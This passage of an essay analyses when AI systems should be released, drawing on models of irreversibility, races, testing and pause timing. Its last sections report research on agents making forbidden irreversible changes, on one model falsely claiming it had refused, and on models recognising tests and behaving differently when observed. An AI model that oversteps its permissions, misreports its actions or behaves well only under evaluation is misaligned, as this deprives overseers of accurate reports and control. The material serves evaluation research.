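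If nobody can reverse adoption, the total expected payoff with a chance of harm μ is

(1 + x)(1 − 10μ) + 9μ × x × (1 − x)

The first term is the payoff without learning, and the second is the value of learning. The technology is harmful with probability μ, the harm is discovered with probability x, and the regulator can then withhold only the share 1 − x that it has not yet released. A larger first release makes discovery more likely but leaves less to withhold.

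The next table applies Gans's model to two probabilities of harm, one below and one above the 10% at which adoption breaks even. Laboratory research, where it works, is assumed to expose any harm by the end of the first period.

| Can the regulator reverse adoption? | Where harm comes to light | Best first step, 8% chance of harm | Best first step, 11% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only in use | 100% | 100% |
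| Yes | In the laboratory | 100% | 0% |
| No | Only in use | 64% | 45% |
| No | In the laboratory | 0% | 0% |
| No | Nowhere in time | 100% | 0% |

(Some formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript do not follow from the payoffs in its proofs, so these figures come from maximising the payoffs directly.)

Compared with the last row, learning by use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. It does not make full irreversible adoption attractive to anyone who would otherwise refuse it.

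The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay also depends on irreversibility. If η is zero, the right-hand side of their condition is zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive. They chose independent learning mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might speed up learning. Gans agrees that irreversibility gives an optimistic regulator a reason to slow down.

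Which account of learning is more realistic probably depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with a cyberattack. They will struggle to find out there how schools will change once every student has the model, because, as Gans points out, laboratory tests capture direct effects and not the ways people adapt to one another. But slow social harms like these are also among the hardest to reverse, and Acemoglu and Lensman's example of irreversibility is the use of language models in secondary schools. Learning by use may therefore be most necessary for the harms where it risks the most lasting damage.

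### Partial release as a way to buy information

In Gans's model, the best irreversible first step is large because a release to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of exposing a harm. Real pilots can reveal much more for their size. If a fault shows up for one user in a thousand, a pilot with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of exposing it, even if the full release would reach 3 million people. With an 8% chance of harm, such a pilot would raise the total payoff from 0.49 to about 0.88. Fisher and Hanemann argued more generally that the right amount of development depends on how quickly information runs into diminishing returns.

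The same pilot has a 0.3% chance of exposing a fault that affects one user in a million, and no chance of exposing a harm that arises only when almost everyone uses the system. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, shows that for companies adopting AI, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the information it provides is worth more than it costs. A release does not meet that condition just by being small.

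Weights cannot be partly released in this sense. Once anyone can copy them, x is effectively 1, and the value of learning, 9μ × x × (1 − x), is zero. A developer who wants to learn from use before publishing weights should first offer hosted access to the model.

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) makes this requirement about order precise. A controller must operate a machine safely without knowing which of several models describes the machine. It "commits" when it takes the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if one of the dangerous models were true. Only evidence that arrives before that action can justify it, because the observation the action produces comes too late.

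In one of Saligrama's examples, a controller runs a device that is either healthy or worn. Stronger commands earn more and produce sensor readings that help show which it is, but on a worn device they also use up a fixed margin for heat. The heat and the evidence both grow with the square of the command, so spreading the margin over many small commands yields no extra evidence. The controller can therefore collect only a fixed amount of evidence before it risks overheating a worn device. The amount it needs increases with the length of the run, because Saligrama requires a lower risk of violation on longer runs.

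As a result, the controller may indefinitely have to treat a healthy device as worn. If the strongest command is 1 and a worn device can safely take squared commands totaling 1, the controller could earn 100 over 100 rounds with a healthy device, but only 10 if it stays within the worn device's limit. Over 10,000 rounds, the figures are 10,000 and 100. More time does not help the controller learn the device's condition when every informative experiment uses up the same limited margin.

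A laboratory could face a similar limit if it gave copies of its weights to outside testers. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking and the laboratory will accept a total risk of about 1%, which allows ten testers. If each tester has a 5% chance of finding a given fault, all ten will miss it about 60% of the time. Postponing the release would not allow the laboratory to add more testers.

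Saligrama also proves that the controller can approach the performance of one that knows the true model if it has a safe experiment that keeps yielding information and that it can repeat from the same starting point. In a braking example, braking as hard as possible is both the safest action and an informative one. Hosted pilots come closer to meeting these conditions than distributed copies do, provided that the developer can restore the earlier situation after each pilot.

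### Cheap patches and costly pivots

Most developers make a series of releases, some easier to undo than others. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm with two kinds of upgrade. Patches, such as a small retraining or a change in speed or price, are cheap and easy to reverse, while pivots, such as a new base model, are expensive and harder to reverse. The firm's technical position and reputation drift at random, and outsiders learn about them only from noisy results that the firm publishes.

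The best policy has two triggers and two targets. When the firm's position falls to the lower trigger, the firm issues a patch, which moves the position to the first target. When the position rises to the upper trigger, the firm pivots, which moves it to the second target. The firm waits while its position is between the triggers. At each trigger, the firm is indifferent between acting and waiting, because the value of waiting equals the value at the target minus the cost of getting there. This produces long waits, frequent patches and rare pivots, which Buhai thinks resembles the release history of AI companies.

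The earlier example suggests separating safety standards in a similar way. A developer needed to be 91% confident to make a release it could withdraw at a loss of 1, and 99% confident to make one it could not withdraw. Applying the stricter standard to every patch would delay useful repairs, and publishing weights under the looser one would be reckless.

Buhai's model also predicts that firms will announce a pause in publishing performance and safety results shortly before a major release. If that is right, outsiders would stop receiving this evidence just when they most need it. Waiting would have little quasi-option value for a regulator or customer who relies on the firm's own reports, even though the firm would continue to learn. Buhai proposes ways to measure such pauses but does not measure them, so the prediction is untested. The model also concerns the firm's value, so it does not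 show when a pivot would be safe enough for the public.

### When a rival can release first

Waiting is worth less if a rival might release first. In the first example, suppose this happens with probability r and leaves the laboratory with nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.828 × (1 − r), and releasing now is better once r exceeds about 76%. The threshold is high because waiting avoids so much expected harm.

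But that calculation assumes that a laboratory which waits is safe from the rival's mistakes. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a catastrophe that would hurt both developers equally, whichever of them caused it. Let π be the probability that the release is safe, V the prize, I the cost of releasing and D the harm to each developer from a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

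first to release: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. Being first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Releasing is worthwhile in itself only when πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D.

Suppose π is 0.92 and I is 0.1. A developer will release to beat its rival if the prize is above 0.11. But the release has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 0.89 when the harm D is 9, or above 7.93 when D is 90. Increasing the harm tenfold does not make either developer more cautious, but it greatly widens the range of prizes for which both would release at an expected loss.

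The incentive is even stronger for a developer who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own probability of safety at 92% and the rival's at 90%, being first is worth an extra 0.02 × D, so a larger possible catastrophe makes it release sooner. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive. In the example with D = 9, guaranteeing the second developer about 47% of the prize would eliminate the range of premature releases.

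The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will release if the developer waits. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of release and does not calculate the value of both sides waiting longer. If the rival also waits, both learn the truth and share the benefit of 0.9. With a prize of 1 and, for simplicity, no cost of releasing, waiting is better at D = 9 if the chance that the rival also waits is above 81%. At D = 90, a chance above 12% is enough. A larger shared catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for waiting unless the rival is certain to release.

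Other work supports this qualification. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the AI race has already begun. The crux is therefore how much a developer can expect its rival to wait, which proposals for AI companies to slow down together are meant to change.

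### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can also cause delay, because a firm can learn whether a kind of technology is safe by letting a rival release it first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release in either of two periods. A firm that waits can run its own tests, which may miss a fault, and can watch what happens to its rival, whose technology may share flaws with its own. Whichever firm releases first keeps the larger share of the market later, and either can withdraw a system that proves unsafe.

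A simplified version in which the two systems share all their flaws shows how both problems arise. There is an 80% chance that both systems are safe. Serving the whole market with a safe product earns 1 per period, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market in the second period. If both firms release together, they split profits and losses equally.

- **Too early:** An unsafe release costs 4.5, and testing for one period would reveal the truth. If both firms wait, each expects 0.40. If one releases alone, it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.10 in the first period and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in the second, a total of 0.46. The other firm then does better by releasing as well. Both end up with 0.35, less than if they had waited.
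- **Too late:** An unsafe release costs 7, and testing reveals nothing. A firm that releases alone expects −0.60 and then 0.56, a total of −0.04. Its rival would expect 0.24 from watching and following only if the system was safe. Neither firm goes first, although an early release would earn the two of them 0.20 together.

In the full model, Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to release too early when the risk is fairly low and too late when it is higher. At still higher risks, neither firm would release in the first period even if they cooperated. A stronger first-mover advantage and more closely shared flaws both make a race more likely. A race can also occur only because each firm expects the other to release early.

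These results depend on firms being able to withdraw a system after release. Choi and colleagues note that a firm that could not do so would gain nothing from discovering through its own release that the system was unsafe. A rival could still learn from the mistake, so the incentive to let someone else release first would remain.

"Too late" here means too late for the firms' joint profit. When a catastrophe would do great harm to the public, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually best off if neither firm releases in the first period, unless later benefits count for much more than early ones. A delay that lowers the firms' profit may therefore be best for the public. They calculate that a single firm would release at the best time for society if it were liable for the harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If consumers gain as much as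 the firm does, the firm would pay for half of the harm. With two firms, this liability would align only their joint interest with society's, and each firm would still have its own reasons to rush or wait.

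## Choosing a release date when readiness improves with time

In most of the models so far, a system was either ready or not, and waiting only revealed which. But developers also use the time before release to fix the problems they find. This makes a later release safer, and the developer has to decide when another day of repairs is no longer worthwhile.

### When to stop testing software

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed a curve for the number of faults that testers can expect to find by day t:

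m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which testers find each one. If a = 100 and b = 0.05 a day, testers find about 39 faults in the first ten days and about 24 in the next ten, because fewer are left.

Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate the costs that Goel and Okumoto attached to this curve. Fixing a fault costs c1 before release and a larger amount, c2, afterwards. Each day of testing costs c3, which can include the cost of a late release. If the developer releases the software on day T and retires it on day L, the expected total cost is

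C(T) = c1 m(T) + c2[m(L) − m(T)] + c3 T

One more day of testing costs c3. On that day testers find about ab e^(−bT) faults, and each one saves c2 − c1. The developer should stop when the saving has fallen to the cost:

ab e^(−bT) (c2 − c1) = c3

T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

With a = 100, b = 0.05, c2 − c1 = 10 and c3 = 5, the release date T* is ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 days. By then testers have found 90 of the 100 faults and are finding one every two days, which saves 5 a day, the same as the daily cost of testing. If a day of testing cost 50 or more, the developer should release without testing. If T* came after the retirement date, the developer should never release.

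The number of faults left at the best release date is c3/[b(c2 − c1)], which is 10 in the example. It doesn't depend on the initial number of faults, a, so a program that starts with more faults needs more testing but should be released with the same number left.

The formula requires the developer to know a in advance, and developers rarely do. Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows addressed this in 1988 by treating the total number of faults as unknown. Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), in *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts*, summarise their approach as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from faults that remain. For a large program with the detection curve above, it leads to a simple rule. If testers have found K faults by day t, about K/(e^(bt) − 1) remain. The developer should stop as soon as

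b(c2 − c1) × K/(e^(bt) − 1) ≤ c3

In the example, this means stopping when the estimated number of remaining faults falls to 10.

| Faults at the start (unknown to the developer) | Day on which testing typically stops | Faults found by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 40 |
| 100 | 46 | 90 |
| 200 | 60 | 190 |

As in the Bayesian stopping recursion for a single system, the results so far determine whether to continue testing. But the developer still has to know b. If testers search less effectively than the developer thinks, they find few faults, and the developer underestimates how many remain and stops testing too early.

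The best release date also depends on the shape of the curve. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe an S-shaped alternative by Ohba, in which testers find faults slowly at first because some faults hide others. If a = 100 and the rate parameter is again 0.05, the best release date under that curve is about day 72. But the first day of testing saves almost nothing, so a manager who stopped as soon as a day of testing cost more than it saved would stop on the first day.

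### One catastrophic fault

Using a single cost per fault is reasonable when faults are numerous and similar. Suppose that, besides the 100 ordinary faults, there is a 10% chance of one fault that would do 100,000 units of damage. Testers would find it at a tenth of the usual rate, because it appears only in unusual conditions.

The expected damage from this fault is 10,000. Spreading it over all the faults raises the average damage from a missed fault from 10 to about 110, and the formula then gives a release date of 94 days. But if the catastrophic fault exists, there is still a more than 60% chance that testers won't have found it by then. Treating it separately gives a much later date, because a day of testing on day T reduces the expected damage from this fault by 50e^(−0.005T), which does not fall to 5 until about day 460.

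Testers would find almost nothing for most of those 460 days, since they would have found nearly all the ordinary faults by day 100. Under Dalal and Mallows's rule with the ordinary costs, they would have stopped around day 46. Looking for a rare catastrophe may therefore require a long run of clean tests, even though that looks wasteful when judged by the number of faults found.

Chakraborty and colleagues also object to counting faults, for a different reason. They define a fault's size as the number of inputs that would eventually reach it. One large fault on a path that most inputs take can make a program less reliable than many small ones on side paths. They recommend stopping when the predicted total size of the faults in the next phase of testing falls below a set limit.

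This measures how often a fault would take effect but not how much damage it would do. Chakraborty and colleagues call a fault harmless if hardly any input reaches it. Such a fault may be harmless in a billing program, but not in an AI system that one user in a million could use to build a weapon. The cost c2 also makes sense only if somebody can repair the fault after release, and nobody can repair every copy of published weights.

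### People who cannot wait

Delay also harms people whom an earlier decision would have helped. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) study a planner who has B treatments for N people, such as housing vouchers or places in a dropout prevention programme. Each person has a fixed chance of failing in each period, for example by losing a home or leaving school. In every period the planner looks for a warning sign from each person, and people at higher risk show one more often. A person who fails leaves the group, and the planner can no longer help them.

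In a small example of the trade-off, a planner has ten treatments for 100 people over two periods. Each treatment prevents all later failures for the person treated. The planner can treat ten people at random now, or wait one period, learn everyone's risk and treat the ten highest-risk people who remain. The average initial chance of failing is 9.5% per period in every row.

| Chance of failing per period | Failures prevented by treating now | Failures prevented by waiting |
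|---|---|---|
| 9.5% for everyone | 1.81 | 0.95 |
| 50% for ten people, 5% for the rest | 1.63 | 2.75 |
| 90% for ten people, about 0.6% for the rest | 1.09 | 0.95 |

The planner learns nothing useful by waiting when everyone has the same risk. When risks are very unequal, most high-risk people have failed by the time the planner can identify them. Waiting works best when risks are moderately unequal. A larger budget favours acting early, because careful selection matters less when the planner can treat many people. In the middle row, 50 treatments would prevent 8.1 failures if given now but only 4.75 after waiting.

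Shirali and colleagues prove more general results. If the planner must use all the treatments at one date, and they work perfectly, waiting beyond period t* cannot help:

t* = T/2 + [1 + G/4 + (γ + 1/γ)/4] × [1 + (γ + 1) ln(N/B)]

T is the number of periods. γ is always above 1, and a higher γ means that people at a given risk show warning signs more often. G is low when inequality is high, and zero when every level of risk is equally common. With T = 100, γ = 2 and G = 0, the latest useful date is period 63 if the planner can treat 10% of people, and period 55 if it can treat half. With less inequality (G = 4) and a 10% budget, the latest useful date is period 71.

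The formula gives only an upper limit on the best date, and that limit always falls after the halfway point. For short horizons, the limit rules out no dates because it falls after the last period. In an eight-period version of the example with a 10% budget, t* would be about 17. The evidence for short horizons comes from simulations by Shirali and colleagues, based on a US study that began following students in 1988. In these simulations, the planner could spread treatments over time. It was best to spend earlier when the budget rose from 5% to 20% of students, and also when inequality was greater in the distributions they tried.

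They also found that waiting can make the planner worse at ranking people by risk, even as each individual prediction improves. The people who are easiest to identify as high-risk tend to fail first, which leaves a group that is harder to rank. Similarly, in software testing, the faults that remain are the hardest to find.

### Where to place one pause

A developer that can delay only once must also decide when to do so. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that starts with an AI able to automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which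 has proposed rules for slowing AI development.

In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from operating the current model and builds up month by month, and the rest comes from each step to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the current model remains in use. Safety research during the pause adds knowledge that lowers all later danger by the same proportion.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk is a hazard of 1.386. If the laboratory resumes its original path afterwards, the hazard that a short pause saves per month is

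(rate at which research lowers later hazard) × (hazard still ahead) − (monthly hazard of standing still)

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. An early pause is valuable because almost all the danger is still ahead and the current model is not yet very dangerous. Later, a pause can prevent less danger, and staying with the current model is riskier. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good, even though three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in about the last three months.

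A later pause can have two advantages. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from a recent model may apply better to the final one. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves the computing it uses for capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
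|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting later is better only if the extra protection afterwards outweighs the protection lost in the meantime plus any extra danger during the pause. This holds in the last row, where Gan's formulas imply that by month 9.2 research is about 22% more productive than at the start and 57% of what the laboratory learns will still apply to the final model, up from 50%.

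Even then, choosing the best month lowers the risk by only three percentage points, while whether early knowledge lasts changes it by about 15 points. A laboratory deciding when to pause should therefore first find out how well its safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. The best start dates depend on the assumption that danger is low at first and rises steeply, but not on the 75% figure.

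A limit on monthly danger can change the best start date. With the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling of 0.15 on the monthly hazard, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. If the pause started earlier, 12 months of research would not leave enough lasting protection for the final models, and if it started later, the laboratory would already have exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which leaves a total risk of 32%, higher than it would be without the ceiling. No start date for this kind of pause would meet a ceiling of about 0.05, which is close to one that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

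Gan also finds that an early pause could help even if safety research achieved nothing. The laboratory's computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the laboratory would later spend less time in each dangerous stage. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by about five percentage points for this reason alone, while one that started after month 12.8 would raise it. This finding depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when the laboratory takes it quickly, but critics of pauses often fear that it is.

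### When the people waiting are mortal

Gan limits the delay to 12 months because a rival might catch up. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a different drawback of delay, that people die of ordinary causes while they wait. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive counted.

In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, or a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. If the choice were between launching now and never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97%.

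Waiting is a third option, because safety research lowers the risk P(t) by a fixed proportion each year. Launching after t years gives a life expectancy of

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

A person's expected remaining life is the time they can expect to live before the launch, plus the chance that they survive until the launch times the chance that it succeeds times the 1,400 years they could then expect to live. If the risk of failure is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points. But the person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success. This lowers their chance of a long life by about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait.

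The best policy is again a threshold. For each rate of progress, there is a level of risk at which to launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 5% | Wait if 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

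(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A reader corrected it in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible. Bostrom then adds discounting of the future, a better quality of life after launch, and risk aversion. These additions change many of the dates, but he still finds that delays should be modest in most settings.

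Bostrom also considers a pause between building a superintelligent system and deploying it. Researchers could then study the real system, so he assumes that safety would improve quickly at first. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for the following five years and at 2% a year after that. The best pause is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it.

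Those pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the assumed timetable largely determines the result. The timetable also explains much of the difference from Gan. Safety research becomes three times as productive in Gan's most favourable case for a late pause. In Bostrom's scenarios with an earlier development phase, it becomes more than ten times as productive once the system exists, though nobody has measured either number.

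If tests can reveal how risky the system is, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk. People gain in both cases because the launch comes sooner if the system passes and later if it fails.

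The case for a short pause also depends on ordinary death rates staying high. In the scenario above, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if other medical advances cut death rates to the level expected after a successful launch. Halving the discount rate as well would raise it to 14.9 years.

### Who counts

Most of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns the decision to count only people now alive, and only the length and quality of their lives. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Oliver Habryka argued that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality.

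Bostrom replied that this is not his all-things-considered view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is worth working out separately. He accepted that concern for children favours a later launch, but noted that concern for parents favours an earlier one. He also said that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

In the most damaging reply, the reader who corrected Bostrom's table kept his model but changed one assumption, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch then grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The delay grows so much because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so launching much later reduces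 what people now alive could gain by a fairly small share.

That average combines very different outcomes for different people, however. In the model, about 24% of people now alive would die during an 11-year wait, compared with 2% during an 8-month one. Most of the others would be better off, because the launch would be safer. Most of the harm from waiting would fall on old and sick people, and Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritises the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch.

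Counting only humanity's survival would delay the launch further. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, the same 20% launch risk would justify waiting about 29 years, until the launch risk had fallen below 1%. People who agree about how dangerous the system is and how quickly it is improving could therefore still disagree by decades about when to launch it.

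## What goes wrong when signals are badly calibrated

Every calculation so far has assumed that the decision-maker knows how reliable the evidence is. A laboratory that uses the wrong error rates can follow the best policy exactly and still lose heavily.

### The three tests with a weaker test

The laboratory in the earlier example started with a 50% belief that its system was ready and released it only after three straight passes. It stood to gain 1 from releasing a ready system and lose 9 from releasing an unready one, and it assumed that unready systems pass each test 30% of the time. In this variation, they actually pass 60% of the time, while ready systems still pass 90%.

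Out of 100 ready systems, 73 pass all three tests, as before. Out of 100 unready ones, the laboratory expects about 3 to get through, but 22 do. The correct belief after three passes is therefore 77%, not 96%, and releasing needs at least 90%. The expected payoff of the plan before test costs is

0.5 × 0.9³ × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6³ × 9 = −0.61

The laboratory expected to gain 0.243. If it had known the true rate, it would have abandoned the system without testing it, because three passes could not have justified a release. Testing would have been worthwhile only if the laboratory could run at least seven tests.

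The error compounds because the laboratory triples the odds after each pass when it should multiply them by only 1.5. Its odds are twice what they should be after one pass, four times after two, and eight times after three.

| Straight passes | Laboratory's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 77% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 84% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 92% |

After six passes, the laboratory thinks the system has a 1 in 730 chance of being unready, but the true chance is about 1 in 12.

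A larger test budget can increase the loss from miscalibration. With five tests, the plan that looked best earlier releases the system after four passes and allows one failure, unless the first test fails. The laboratory expects this plan to earn 0.313 before test costs. At the true false-pass rate, it loses 0.86, more than the three-test plan loses. After four passes and a failure, the laboratory is 92% confident when it should be 56% confident, so it releases the system on evidence too weak to justify release.

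The opposite mistake costs less. A laboratory that assumes a rate of 60% when the truth is 30% abandons the system and forgoes the 0.202 that three tests would have earned after costs. The overconfident laboratory loses 0.65 after costs. Small errors around the break-even point are equally expensive in both directions: releasing at a true belief of 89% loses 0.1 on average, and withholding at 91% forgoes 0.1. But the true belief can be at most 10 points above break-even, and it can be up to 90 points below. The worst mistaken withholding therefore forgoes 1, while the worst mistaken release loses 9. (The asymmetry reverses for something like an urgent security patch, if withholding a good one does more harm than releasing a bad one.)

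### Noise mistaken for precision

Scores can mislead in the same way. In the earlier model of noisy scores, half of all scores are correct and the rest are random draws between 0 and 1, so a version with score S has an expected value of 0.5S + 0.25. If a release is worthwhile only when the version's expected value is at least 0.7, the score must be at least 0.9, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.7.

A laboratory that takes the scores at face value sets its cutoff at 0.7. The versions it releases have an average score of 0.85, so it expects to gain 0.15 on each, on average. But their true average value is 0.675, so it loses 0.025 on each instead. With the correct cutoff, it would release a third as many versions and gain 0.025 on each.

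Screening more versions does not solve this, because a very high score is often partly luck. The best of ten scores averages 0.91, but the version with that score is worth only 0.70 on average. The expected value of the top scorer never rises above 0.75, however many versions the laboratory screens.

### How little one clean run proves

A single run of an AI agent can be a much weaker test than one with a 60% false-pass rate. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated business system, for a total of 2,128 runs. An agent caused damage if it made an irreversible change that the task did not allow, such as deleting records for an unrelated case or making a change before the approval board had agreed to it. Khurdi detected damage by comparing the database before and after each run.

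No model caused damage on the same task in every run, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. In the development set, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once. On average, 80% of such a pair's runs were clean, so testing a pair only once would usually have missed the problem.

The confirming evidence is weaker. For three models that Khurdi held back until the method was settled, the figure was 57.5%, but it rests on five damaging pairs, and Khurdi had decided beforehand that at least eight were necessary. Weighting each pair by its number of damaging runs, another reading of the original plan, lowers the figure to 49.4%. The 80% figure is also less reliable because Khurdi had used the same development models to calibrate the tasks.

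On one task, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, or about 16%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no damage in n runs is 0.84ⁿ. This is 5.2% after 17 runs and 4.3% after 18, so an auditor needs 18 clean runs to bring it below 5%. But 32 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. Khurdi's 95% interval is 5% to 33%, so the number of clean runs needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 55.

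At this damage rate, an unready system has a clean run 84% of the time, so as a test like those in the three-test example, one run has a false-pass rate of 84%. Even if ready systems never cause damage, three clean runs raise a 50% belief that the system is ready to only 63%.

Because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, the study does not show how common such damage is in ordinary use. It also cannot rule out tasks that fail every time. None of the five held-out pairs failed every time, but up to 45% of damaging pairs could still do so.

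The false-pass rate also depends on what the grader checks. In 12 of 16 runs on the task that required the board's approval, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcripts would have passed all 12. The simulation's checker passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs by the held-out models on this task, because it checked only two fields and the damage was elsewhere.

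Even an accurate record of failures can support very different conclusions. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous, such as setting up its own servers. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing all four steps in deployment is at most 1%. The record supports this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the first step, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has finished.

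The risk grows much faster with the number of attempts when failures don't erase progress. Let p be the small chance of succeeding at each of the four steps and B the number of attempts. The chance of finishing is about B × p⁴ if every failure erases all progress, and about (B × p)⁴/24 if none does. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the chance of finishing in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

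Both guarantees assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the evaluation does not test this assumption.

### Models that recognise a test

The assumption fails if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Suppose an unready model always passes when it detects a test and otherwise passes 30% of the time. If it detects 43% of the tests, its overall false-pass rate is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 60%. That alone would turn the original three-test example into the losing one.

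Recent models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of both and asked which were which. Depending on the model, they rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also did not measure whether models act on what they notice. Abdelnabi and Salem tested this in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) by altering the internal activity that accompanies test recognition. When they suppressed this activity, compliance with harmful requests rose from 20% to 42% in one model, Qwen3, and fell from 36% to 29% in another, QwQ.

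A model that thinks it is being tested may become more or less careful. The kind of test it thinks it is in seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A laboratory therefore cannot correct its results by subtracting a standard amount to account for test recognition.

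Alignment tests have tended to make leading models look safer than they are. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research described an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. OpenAI has also acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

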